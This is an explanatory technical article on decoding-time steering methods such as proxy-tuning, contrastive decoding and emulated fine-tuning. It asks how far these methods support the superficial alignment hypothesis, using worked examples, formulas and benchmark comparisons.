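# Decoding-time steering of base language models as a test of the superficial alignment hypothesis

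## What does it mean to call alignment superficial, and how can decoding test it?

Decoding-time steering techniques change what a language model writes without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Steering alters those probabilities or the rule for picking a token. Researchers have applied it to base models, which have had only pretraining on general text. A steered base model often answers much like a tuned model, which is a base model trained further to follow instructions. Several research groups have taken this as evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that the further training teaches mostly style and format, while knowledge and ability come from pretraining.

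### How a language model chooses its next token

Suppose a base model receives the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and, to keep the arithmetic small, can continue with only three tokens: "What", "The" or "Paris". The network computes a raw score, or logit, for each. Let the logits be 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that are positive and sum to one:

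$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

"What" has a probability of 67 per cent, "The" 24 and "Paris" 9. A greedy decoder always takes the most probable token, so it writes "What", and the text will probably become a list of quiz questions. A sampling decoder draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would write "The" about one time in four. Many systems also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a temperature of one changes nothing, a temperature near zero turns sampling into greedy decoding, and a very high temperature makes all tokens about equally likely.

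Adding 2 to the logit of "The" raises its probability to 71 per cent and lowers that of "What" to 26, even though the logit of "What" hasn't changed. Each probability depends on all the logits, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes, because the probabilities share the softmax's denominator. The greedy decoder now writes "The". The model computes its next logits from the prompt plus that token, so one changed token can change everything after it. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that a base model can answer a user's question fluently once its reply opens with "Thank you for asking! The".

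The usual measure of how far such a change has moved a distribution is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a distribution $P$ and a reference $Q$ it is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

which is zero when the two are identical. In the example the steered distribution has a divergence of 0.47 from the original, using natural logarithms. Swapping the two gives 0.45, so the order matters.

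### What tuning changes

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both correctly name George W. Bush. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, gives the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

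Tuning has up to three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but on prompts paired with good answers. Lambert credits it with teaching the model the question-and-answer format. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons to score whole responses, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Lambert says this mostly affects style, with a smaller gain in capability. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and raises performance on them. Lambert dates the name of this third method to autumn 2024, more than a year after the superficial alignment hypothesis appeared. The hypothesis was about the two older stages, and it fits them better than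 it fits the third.

Preference training usually penalizes KL divergence from the starting model, which keeps the reward from moving the model too far from ordinary text. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) treat every kind of fine-tuning as a search for the distribution with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for divergence from the base model.

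### The hypothesis and the LIMA experiment

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the hypothesis its name and standard wording in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. The quiz example helps explain the word "subdistribution". Pretraining text contains lists of questions, forum arguments, encyclopedia entries and helpful answers, and on this view tuning selects the helpful answers from the range the model can already produce. Zhou and colleagues inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a model.

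Zhou and colleagues tested the corollary by fine-tuning LLaMa 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. The prompts were varied, but the answers all followed the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 test prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, Google Bard's in 58 per cent and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had gone through preference training, in 65 per cent. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues conceded that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt often produced a weak answer.

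Preference judgements on open-ended prompts reward how an answer reads as well as whether it is correct, so they can favour a less accurate model. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. On GSM8K's test questions, the LIMA copy got 14.7 per cent right and the GSM8K copy 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's responses 84.4 per cent of the time. The accuracy comparison favours the copy trained on GSM8K problems, but it still shows that a win rate of the kind LIMA relied on can miss a large difference in ability.

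Raghavendra and colleagues also split the hypothesis into separate claims: that knowledge comes entirely from pretraining, that tuning is largely about style and teaches no new capabilities, and that a few examples saturate performance. They found that style and formatting errors stopped improving after about 100 examples while reasoning kept improving, and they call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. Their version is stricter than the original, though. It replaces LIMA's "almost entirely" with "entirely", and tuning a model sufficiently may take far fewer examples than reaching the point where more examples stop helping. Lambert agrees that base models hold a great deal of ability that tuning draws out, but thinks "superficial" is the wrong word for a process that can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and so score higher on reasoning tests.

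In AI safety, "alignment" often means that a system's goals or values match those of the people it serves, but most papers on this hypothesis use the word more narrowly. For Lin and colleagues, "alignment tuning" is supervised fine-tuning plus reinforcement learning from human feedback, which produces an assistant that follows instructions and meets people's expectations of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. LIMA's training data included 13 safety examples, and the trained model responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) write "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion, and keep the hypothesis's old name only for historical reasons. Evidence that this sort of alignment is superficial therefore concerns how chat assistants behave, and has little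 direct bearing on whether a model holds particular values.

### Few examples, few parameters, or no change to the weights

The hypothesis leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" undefined, and its supporters have argued for it in ways that do not obviously measure the same thing. Vergara-Browne and colleagues sort the arguments into three views:

- The data view: adaptation is superficial because a few examples suffice. LIMA is the main exhibit.
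- The parametric view: adaptation is superficial because few parameters need to change. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains small added components that amount to less than one per cent of a model's parameters.
- The inference-control view: adaptation is superficial because the weights can stay frozen while only the procedure for generating text changes.

Decoding-time steering tests the inference-control view, as does prompting a base model with a few well-chosen examples. The same system can support one view and count against another. For example, a base model steered by a tuned seven-billion-parameter model passes the inference-control test without any change to its own weights, but the tuned model may have needed a very large training set, which would count against the data view. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose comparing all three views on one scale, the length of the shortest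 program that adapts the model.

Steering has an advantage over LIMA as evidence. Lin and colleagues call LIMA's support for the hypothesis indirect, and they look for direct support by comparing the next-token probabilities of base and tuned models at the same positions in a text. This shows where the two models differ. Steering lets an experimenter change which tokens the base model produces at those positions and see whether the rest of the tuned model's behaviour follows.

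### The logic of the test

An experimenter freezes a large base model, steers it while it generates, and scores its answers against those of the unsteered model and of a tuned model of the same size. If the steered model comes close to the tuned one, that level of performance did not require changing the large model's weights. It does not follow that tuning would have taught the model only style, because what the steered model gets right could come from its frozen weights, the steering signal, or both together. The result supports the hypothesis only to the extent that the signal supplied style and the weights supplied the substance.

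Benchmark scores can leave it unclear whether a steered model's ability comes from the large base model or from the guide, the small tuned model whose predictions steer it. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model. On GSM8K, the base model alone answered 9.6 per cent of problems correctly, the guide alone 23.0, the steered model 32.0, and the directly tuned 70-billion-parameter model 51.8. The larger model must have contributed something to the nine points by which the steered model beat its guide. The scores alone do not show whether the other 23 points reflect ability that the base model already had but could not express without help with the format, or the guide's own arithmetic.

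Guides can carry more than style. Liu and colleagues steered a frozen GPT-3.5 with small models trained on recent events, and its accuracy on questions about those events rose. When they steered Llama-2 base models with a guide trained on code, the steered models usually did no better at programming than the guide by itself. In both cases, steering worked and brought in material from later training.

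One precaution is to use a guide too weak to account for any improvement by itself. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplies a single word whenever a 70-billion-parameter base model's top choice has low probability. The smaller guide is meant to separate the effect of a stylistic prefix from the guide's own capability. This helps, but a smaller model is not always weaker. In the GSM8K scores above, the 7-billion-parameter guide did better than the 70-billion-parameter base model it was steering.

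The mathematics of steering also cannot show that tuning changes only style. Mitchell and colleagues observed in 2023 that the idea that knowledge comes from pretraining had not been extensively tested, and they designed a steering method partly to test it. They write a tuned model's log-probabilities as the base model's log-probabilities plus a difference, the "behaviour delta", and they assign pretraining knowledge to the first term and the gains from fine-tuning to the second. This sum is true by arithmetic for any tuned model, including one that learnt a new language during tuning, so the delta may contain more than style.

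Saying that a base model "already had" an ability raises a more basic difficulty. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a base model gives some probability to every possible text, including correct proofs and working programs. Enough steering could extract any of them. The claim is therefore trivial unless the steering adds little, and most of the literature on the hypothesis involves a dispute over what counts as little.

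Steering a base model may also succeed because the model saw instruction data during pretraining. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, warn that developers increasingly include such data, which gives a "base" model some of the tuning that the experiment is supposed to withhold. They therefore tested OLMo-7B-Feb2024, whose developers did not intentionally include instruction data in pretraining, as well as Llama-2-7B, for which they had no such assurance, and reached similar conclusions with both.

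A failed attempt is ambiguous too, because the cause may be the steering method or the particular base model. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), steered Qwen3 base models matched their tuned counterparts on most benchmarks, while steered Llama-3 base models matched theirs on safety but fell short on helpfulness and honesty. The paper attributes the shortfall to the Llama-3 base models' lack of fluency. Another possible explanation is that the two families were pretrained on different amounts of instruction-like text, though the benchmark scores cannot confirm that.

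### No tuning of the large model, or no tuning at all

Papers on steering often describe their methods as "tuning-free" or as working without fine-tuning, which usually means that nobody tuned the large model. Liu and colleagues steered with a Llama-2 chat model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they aimed to reach the performance of heavily tuned large models "by only tuning smaller models". Methods that steer with a reward model also depend on tuning, because the reward model usually learns from human preferences. These experiments can show that the effects of tuning transfer from one model to another, but not that tuning was unnecessary.

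A few methods use no trained helper. One prompts the base model with examples, and another samples whole responses in a way that favours those to which the base model assigns the highest probability. Hewitt and colleagues wrote a helper by hand, using three rules that slowly raise the probability of ending the response, penalise repeated tokens, and uniformly change the likelihood of 15 particular tokens, including "I" and "should". At each step, they multiplied the helper's probabilities by those of Llama-2-7B. The combination won 24.4 per cent of comparisons against an instruction-tuned version of the same model, while the base model alone won 2.4 per cent. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean equal quality.

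Three rules cannot contain recipes or biographies, so the content of the answers must have come from the base model. Hewitt and colleagues also found that Llama-2-7B, before any tuning, gave an instruction's true response a higher probability than the response to a random other instruction 80.4 per cent of the time, against 77.4 per cent after instruction tuning. The base model could therefore already match answers to requests, but it may have rated some other kind of text as more probable than any answer. The result with the three rules is probably the cleanest evidence that steering can provide for the hypothesis, since it doesn't depend on a tuned model. But it covers only general instruction following, the steered model still lost about three comparisons in four, and the people who wrote the rules presumably had some idea of what an assistant's answer looks like.

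## How does a small tuned model steer a large base model?

Hewitt and colleagues wrote their steering rules by hand, but most researchers take the signal from a trained guide. In proxy-tuning, which Liu and colleagues applied to Llama-2, the guide is a small tuned model. Subtracting the logits of the same small model before tuning from the guide's logits gives the logit offset, which represents how tuning changed the small model's predictions. Adding this offset to the large base model's logits applies the same change to the large model.

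### The proxy-tuning rule

The decoder repeats four steps for every token:

1. The large base model, the guide and the small untuned model each read the prompt and the text so far.
2. Each model computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Call these $s_L$, $s_+$ and $s_-$ respectively.
3. The decoder adds the offset $s_+ - s_-$ to $s_L$ and applies the softmax.
4. It picks a token from the resulting probabilities and appends it to the text that all three models will read next.

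As a formula, the steered distribution is

$$p = \text{softmax}\left(s_L + s_+ - s_-\right)$$

Take the question about the capital of France again, with the same three possible tokens.

| | "What" | "The" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model's logits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Guide's logits | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Small untuned model's logits | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Logit offset | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Steered logits | 1 | 2 | 0 |
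| Probability before steering | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Probability after steering | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

Adding the same number to every logit would leave the softmax unchanged, so the offset affects the output only by changing the odds between tokens. Tuning multiplied the small model's odds of "The" against "What" by about 7.4, and steering multiplies the large model's odds by the same factor. The result also depends on the large model's own logits. If it had given "The" a logit of −3, the same offset would have raised the probability of "The" to only about 4 per cent, and greedy decoding would still have chosen "What".

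Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small untuned model gives high probability to his year of birth and to two cities. The guide, which is the small tuned model, gives high probability only to the cities but doesn't distinguish the right one. Dividing the guide's probabilities by the untuned model's gives a ratio that favours places over years. The large base model already favours the right city, so applying the ratio to its probabilities produces the correct answer. The method depends on tuning leaving the small model's odds between the two cities roughly unchanged. If tuning had made the guide more confident in the wrong city, the ratio would also have pushed the large model towards that city.

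An offset can also favour some claims over others. Liu and colleagues show actual logits for the question "Who really caused 9/11?", where the possible next tokens include "Bush" and the first piece of "terrorists". The offset moves the large model towards the truthful answer. This changes what the answer asserts, though it could also count as a change of register, from conspiracy forum to encyclopedia.

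The offset in these experiments reflected differences in prompts as well as tuning. Liu and colleagues gave the guide the chat format that Llama-2's developers had trained it on, but gave the two base models a plain prompt. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 often misleading questions, they also gave the guide a system message asking for safe and honest answers, which they say "dramatically improves performance" for chat models. The large model did not receive this message, so the offset on that test also includes the message's effect.

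### DExperts and contrastive decoding

Alisa Liu, who led the work on proxy-tuning, had helped develop the formula three years earlier for a narrower purpose. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, wanted to control attributes such as toxicity and sentiment. They called the model whose logits they added the "expert" and the model whose logits they subtracted the "anti-expert", and they multiplied the difference by a strength $\alpha$. Because the softmax exponentiates its inputs, adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities:

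$$\tilde{P}(v) \propto P(v)\left(\frac{P^+(v)}{P^-(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $v$ is a possible next token, $P$ is the base model's distribution, and $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the expert's and anti-expert's. To score highly, a token needs a high probability under both the base model and the expert, and a low one under the anti-expert.

To reduce toxicity, DExperts trained an expert on inoffensive online comments and an anti-expert on toxic ones, then used them to steer GPT-2 Large. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 52.0 per cent to 12.8 per cent when the two models were as large as the base model, and to 11.8 per cent with the smallest pair, so small models were enough to steer this attribute. Proxy-tuning replaces the toxic anti-expert with an untuned model, so the difference between the expert's and anti-expert's predictions reflects everything that tuning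 changed rather than a single attribute.

DExperts also discarded all but the base model's most probable tokens before adding the offset, so steering could only reorder tokens that were already likely. Proxy-tuning omits this safeguard and can promote any token in the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues trained one guide on GSM8K's written solutions, which state the final answer after four hash symbols. At least 99.7 per cent of the steered models' solutions followed this convention, though only the guide had trained on it. The safeguard affects how to interpret a successful experiment, because in LIMA's version of the hypothesis, tuning selects from formats that the base model can already produce. DExperts keeps steering close to those formats, whereas proxy-tuning can impose one that the base model would almost never have written.

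Moving the brackets in the proxy-tuning formula gives a second reading of it:

$$s_L + (s_+ - s_-) = s_+ + (s_L - s_-)$$

The formula can be read as a large base model plus the effect of tuning, or as a small tuned model plus the effect of larger-scale pretraining. The two readings give equal results for every token, so we cannot tell from the formula which model supplied the ability and which was adjusted. Liu and colleagues use the second reading to explain why a small model trained on code usually gained nothing from a larger base model. They suggest that the difference between two general-purpose models adds little to a small model already specialised in programming.

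The bracket on the right is the quantity used in contrastive decoding. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to improve text from base models without tuning. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones, so subtracting a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's penalises those faults and favours what only the large model has learnt. In one of the paper's examples, the large model gives significant probability to repeating "Hawaii" or "Honolulu" and only 0.1 to the correct continuation, "1961", but the subtraction puts "1961" well ahead.

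Subtraction can also give nonsense tokens high scores. In the same example, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ under the large model and $8 \times 10^{-14}$ under the small one. Both probabilities are tiny, but the ratio between them is so large that "NetMessage" scored highest of all. Li and colleagues therefore allow only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's most likely token.

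Mitchell and colleagues noticed that steering could also have this problem, because the ratio of the large base model's probability to the small one's may become huge for tokens that neither predicts well. They tried ignoring that ratio for tokens outside the guide's set of most probable tokens. The mildest filter reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, while the two stricter filters raised them to about 0.35. Helpfulness hardly changed. Rare tokens don't seem to have caused much harm in their experiments.

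*CoGate* (2026), a paper on generating secure code, points out a related weakness. A ratio or difference does not reflect how confident the guide is at a given step. A token whose probability rose from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent with tuning gets a hundredfold boost, even though the guide would almost never write it. A token that rose from 30 to 90 per cent gets only a threefold boost.

### Emulated fine-tuning

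Mitchell and colleagues derived the same rule from the theory of reinforcement learning and called it emulated fine-tuning. The derivation concerns whole responses. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a complete response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the probability that the base model gives to that response, and $r(x,y)$ a reward. Training looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

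The first term is the average reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. To find the maximum, define a new distribution by multiplying the base model's probabilities by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of the products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The result is a tilted distribution, which reweights the base model's probabilities towards responses with high rewards. An extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$, and by about 7.4 when the penalty is weaker, at $\beta = 0.5$.

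Solving the definition for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\right)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so the tilted distribution $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

The argument also runs backwards. Given a tuned model $\pi_{\text{ft}}$ and its base model, one can define a reward for which the tuned model is exactly optimal:

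$$r_{\text{ft}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Mitchell and colleagues call this the implicit reward. Tilting the base model by this reward gives back the tuned model, because the base model's probabilities cancel. Any tuned model has an implicit reward, even one trained only on written examples, without a reward. The implicit reward may not match what the developers wanted. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026), which combines several tuned models at decoding time, distinguishes the rewards that the trained models represent from the rewards used to train them, because training seldom reaches the exact optimum.

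The step from this identity to a steering method is to take the two factors from models of different sizes. Write $B(y)$ for the probability that a base model of one size gives to a response, and $T(y)$ and $U(y)$ for the probabilities from a tuned model of another size and from its untuned version. The steered distribution is then

$$q(y) = \frac{B(y)}{Z_q} \cdot \frac{T(y)}{U(y)}$$

where $Z_q$ makes the probabilities sum to one. When the base model is the larger of the two sizes, a small guide steers it, as in proxy-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues call this up-scaling. In the reverse case, down-scaling, the effect of tuning a large model steers a small base model. That has little practical use, because anyone who can do it already has the large tuned model. It does, however, allow an experimenter to vary the scale of pretraining and the scale of tuning separately and see which of them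 improves factual accuracy or helpfulness.

The derivation of emulated fine-tuning gives the best distribution for the large base model under the small model's implicit reward. Despite its name, the method may not reproduce the result of tuning the large model directly on the same data. Direct tuning might produce a different implicit reward, because a larger model may learn things from the data that a smaller one cannot. Comparing the steered model with a directly tuned one helps to show how similar the two rewards are.

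### From whole responses to single tokens

Computing $Z_q$ is infeasible because it would require a sum over every possible response. Mitchell and colleagues instead apply the formula to one token at a time and make the probabilities sum to one at each step. The result is the proxy-tuning rule, because log-probabilities differ from logits only by a constant that the softmax removes.

Normalising at every step changes the result. In the France example, multiplying the large model's probabilities by the guide's and dividing by the small untuned model's gives three numbers that sum to 0.82, so the decoder scales them up to make the total one. The sum before scaling depends on the text so far, and it is low when the large base model puts most of its probability on tokens that tuning discouraged.

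Suppose that each response is two tokens long and that the openings "Sure" and "Well" are equally likely after steering. Suppose also that the products at the next step sum to 0.8 after "Sure" but 0.4 after "Well". Normalising over whole responses makes "Sure" twice as likely as "Well", because each opening is weighted by the sum that follows it. The token-by-token decoder picks each opening half the time. It chooses the opening without considering the next step, then scales up the products at that step so that they sum to 1.

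Hamidieh and colleagues measured this gap. The probability of a response under the whole-response formula equals its probability under the decoder, multiplied by the sum from each step and divided by the overall constant $Z$. They used this relation to reweight the decoder's samples and estimate what exact sampling would have produced. They combined two, four or eight tuned versions of Qwen3-0.6B, each trained on a different reward that a program could compute, and sampled 64 responses to each of 16 prompts.

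The two distributions differed by a KL divergence of 0.62 to 2.72 per 96-token response, with the largest values for eight models. But reweighting changed the average reward by at most 0.03 standard units, and in all six settings the exact version was further than the token-by-token version from a model trained directly on the combined reward. Token-by-token normalisation was evidently not the main source of error in these tests. However, all the models were the same size and the responses were short, so the gap could be wider when a small model steers a much larger one through a long answer.

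### When the guide is as large as the base model

If the guide has the same size as the base model and comes from it, then $s_L$ and $s_-$ are identical and cancel:

$$s_L + s_+ - s_- = s_+$$

If the small untuned model replaces the large base model, the steered model is exactly the small tuned model. In the France example, the logits become (1.5, 1, 0) plus (−1, 1, 0), or (0.5, 2, 0), which are the guide's own logits. The products at each step now sum to exactly one, so no approximation remains. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) starts its account of proxy-tuning from this identity and presents the method as an approximation to it, in which a smaller pair of models supplies the difference.

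The identity holds whatever the tuning taught, as does the sum of base model and behaviour delta, so a perfect score under these conditions is no evidence that tuning was superficial. Using a 7-billion-parameter guide to steer a 70-billion-parameter base model is some way from this uninformative case, but Liu and colleagues also used the same guide to steer a 13-billion-parameter model, which was less than twice the guide's size.

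### Setting the strength

The plain proxy-tuning rule adds the offset once. A strength setting $\alpha$, carried over from DExperts, scales it:

$$p = \text{softmax}\left(s_L + \alpha\,(s_+ - s_-)\right)$$

At a strength of zero, the base model's output is unchanged. In the France example, a strength of 0.5 makes "What" and "The" equally likely, at 45 per cent each, and a strength of 2 raises "The" to 91 per cent.

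Liu and colleagues kept the strength at 1 in their main experiments, but also varied it from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA. The share of informative answers peaked at 0.4, while the share of truthful answers kept rising. They suggest that a little tuning helps the model address the question, and that more tuning makes it more likely to decline to answer. An answer that makes no claim is unlikely to be judged untruthful, so part of the rise may come from caution rather than knowledge.

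*ProxyThinker* (2025) reports a similar sweep for a 32-billion-parameter model that handles images as well as text, steered by 7-billion-parameter models trained to reason. With one of these guides, the best strength gave 40.3 per cent on MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, compared with 39.2 per cent in the main results. As the strength approached 1.5, the score converged towards that of the guide alone. The paper plots the guide's score as infinite strength, but as $\alpha$ grows in the formula, the decoder increasingly picks the token whose logit was raised most by tuning, which need not be the token the guide ranks first. Strong steering can therefore produce text that none of the three models would produce alone.

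The theory of emulated fine-tuning gives the strength a meaning. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, a separate group led by Tianlin Liu, worked it out for a tuned model and the same-size reference model from which preference training had started. Suppose that this training used a penalty of $\beta$. With a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ instead, the optimum would be

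$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\lambda r/\beta}$$

after normalising. Since $e^{r/\beta}$ is proportional to the tuned model's probability divided by the reference model's, the new optimum is proportional to the reference model multiplied by that ratio to the power $\lambda$. Applied to each token, with $h$ for logits, this becomes

$$p = \text{softmax}\left(\lambda\, h_{\text{tuned}} + (1-\lambda)\, h_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

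A $\lambda$ of zero gives the reference model and a $\lambda$ of one gives the tuned model. Values in between blend the two, and values above one extrapolate beyond the tuned model, as though training had used a weaker penalty. The expression can be rearranged as $h_{\text{ref}} + \lambda(h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{ref}})$, which is the same-size steering rule with a strength setting. Hamidieh and colleagues note that scaling a combined offset also amounts to changing the penalty at the level of whole responses, so steering at a strength of two imitates tuning with half the penalty.

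Liu and colleagues tested decoding-time realignment by comparing summarisation models trained separately at several penalties with a single trained model that they adjusted during generation. They varied $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10 and had Google's PaLM 2 judge the summaries. The adjusted and retrained models generally agreed well, even when $\lambda$ was above one. Some of the higher settings beat the original tuned model, suggesting that its penalty had been too strong.

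Extrapolating too far can make the output less coherent. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, answered a question about how to make a fake credit card with instructions at $\lambda = 0$ and a warning at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 10$, the warning began to lose its grammar and run words together.

### Requirements and computing cost

Adding logits token by token makes sense only if the models share a vocabulary. *ThinkOmni* (2026) gives one formula for contrastive decoding, proxy-tuning and two methods for images, and all four have this requirement. The small tuned model therefore usually has to come from the same family as the base model. A developer may release only a few sizes in a family, which limits how small the tuned model can be.

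*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* removes the need for a shared tokenizer by combining predictions over bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens. A tuned one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 guide, paired with its untuned version, steered Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination consistently outperformed both the large base model and the guide. This is a cleaner test than steering a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model with a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 guide, because the OLMo 2 guide comes from a different family than its base model and has only an eighth of the parameters.

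The decoder also needs the large model's predictions for the whole vocabulary, which commercial providers seldom release. When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the top five tokens and could not continue a partly written response. They therefore had to limit the experiment to multiple-choice questions, which can be answered in one token.

Each token requires one pass through the large model and one through each of the two small models. When Liu and colleagues ran the three models in turn, proxy-tuning took about 2.4 times as long as a directly tuned model at 13 billion parameters and 1.5 times as long at 70 billion, where the small models add relatively less time. A pilot version that ran all three at once, on three processors instead of one, took about as long as the directly tuned model.

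Mitchell and colleagues sped up steering with speculative decoding. The small tuned model drafts a block of tokens by itself. The large and small base models then each process the whole block in one pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token. The decoder computes the steered distribution at every position, keeps the draft up to the first disagreement, and continues from there. The output is identical to that of ordinary steering. On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, drafting blocks of eight tokens raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second, a factor of nearly 2.5. The directly tuned 70-billion-parameter model generated 9.3 tokens per second.

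The method is fast only because the guide's predictions usually match the steered model's. Mitchell and colleagues found that the two distributions were close at most positions and far apart at a few. In an answer about the calories in a cup of chopped cauliflower, the positions where they differed most included part of the calorie figure, where the large model's knowledge could plausibly matter, and the word "weight", where its contribution is less obvious. The guide could have generated most of the answer without the large model.

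## How much of the tuned model's performance does steering recover?

Liu and colleagues' main result is that proxy-tuning with a 7-billion-parameter guide closes 88 per cent of the gap between the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model and the tuned model of the same size. This figure averages five scores. The steered model did better than the tuned one on one score and recovered only about half of the gain on another. Much of the average also reflects what the guide could do by itself.

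### The instruction-tuning experiment

Liu and colleagues used Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model as the guide to steer the 13- and 70-billion-parameter base models, and compared each steered model with Meta's chat model of the same size. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the family, Meta tuned the chat models using 27,540 written examples, plus reward models trained on public data and more than 1.4 million of its own pairwise comparisons. The guide had therefore already been extensively tuned.

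The experiment used four sets of questions, one of them in two formats:

- AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended requests. GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons won.
- On GSM8K, the last number in the response counts as the answer.
- ToxiGen prompts contain a series of hateful statements about one of 14 demographic groups. A classifier decides whether the model's continuation is toxic, so a lower score is better.
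- In one TruthfulQA format, the model picks from up to four options. In the other it writes an answer, which counts only if two classifiers find it both true and informative.

| | AlpacaFarm | GSM8K | ToxiGen (toxic) | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B guide alone | 82.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 55.9 | 81.3 |
| 13B base | 2.1 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| 13B steered | 83.4 | 26.4 | 0.1 | 57.4 | 82.0 |
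| 13B tuned | 87.3 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 61.6 | 80.4 |
| 70B base | 3.7 | 9.6 | 67.4 | 42.3 | 53.9 |
| 70B steered | 88.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
| 70B tuned | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 79.6 |

All scores are percentages. Steering greatly changed both base models. The larger one went from losing almost every AlpacaFarm comparison to winning 88 per cent of them, and it stopped producing toxic continuations.

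### Breaking down the average

To summarise the results, Liu and colleagues calculated the gap closed, which is the steered model's gain over the base model divided by the tuned model's gain:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{steered} - \text{base}}{\text{tuned} - \text{base}}$$

They reported averages of 91.1 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model and 88.1 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter one. The scores in the table give slightly different averages, 91.8 and 87.3. For the larger model, the five parts are:

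- AlpacaFarm: 97 per cent
- GSM8K: 53 per cent
- ToxiGen: 100 per cent
- TruthfulQA, multiple choice: 65 per cent
- TruthfulQA, open answers: 121 per cent

On GSM8K, the steered model scored almost 20 points below the tuned one, which left it 47 percentage points short of full recovery. The average recovery hides much of this shortfall because open TruthfulQA, at 21 percentage points above full recovery, offsets nearly half of it. Without GSM8K, the average would rise to 96 per cent.

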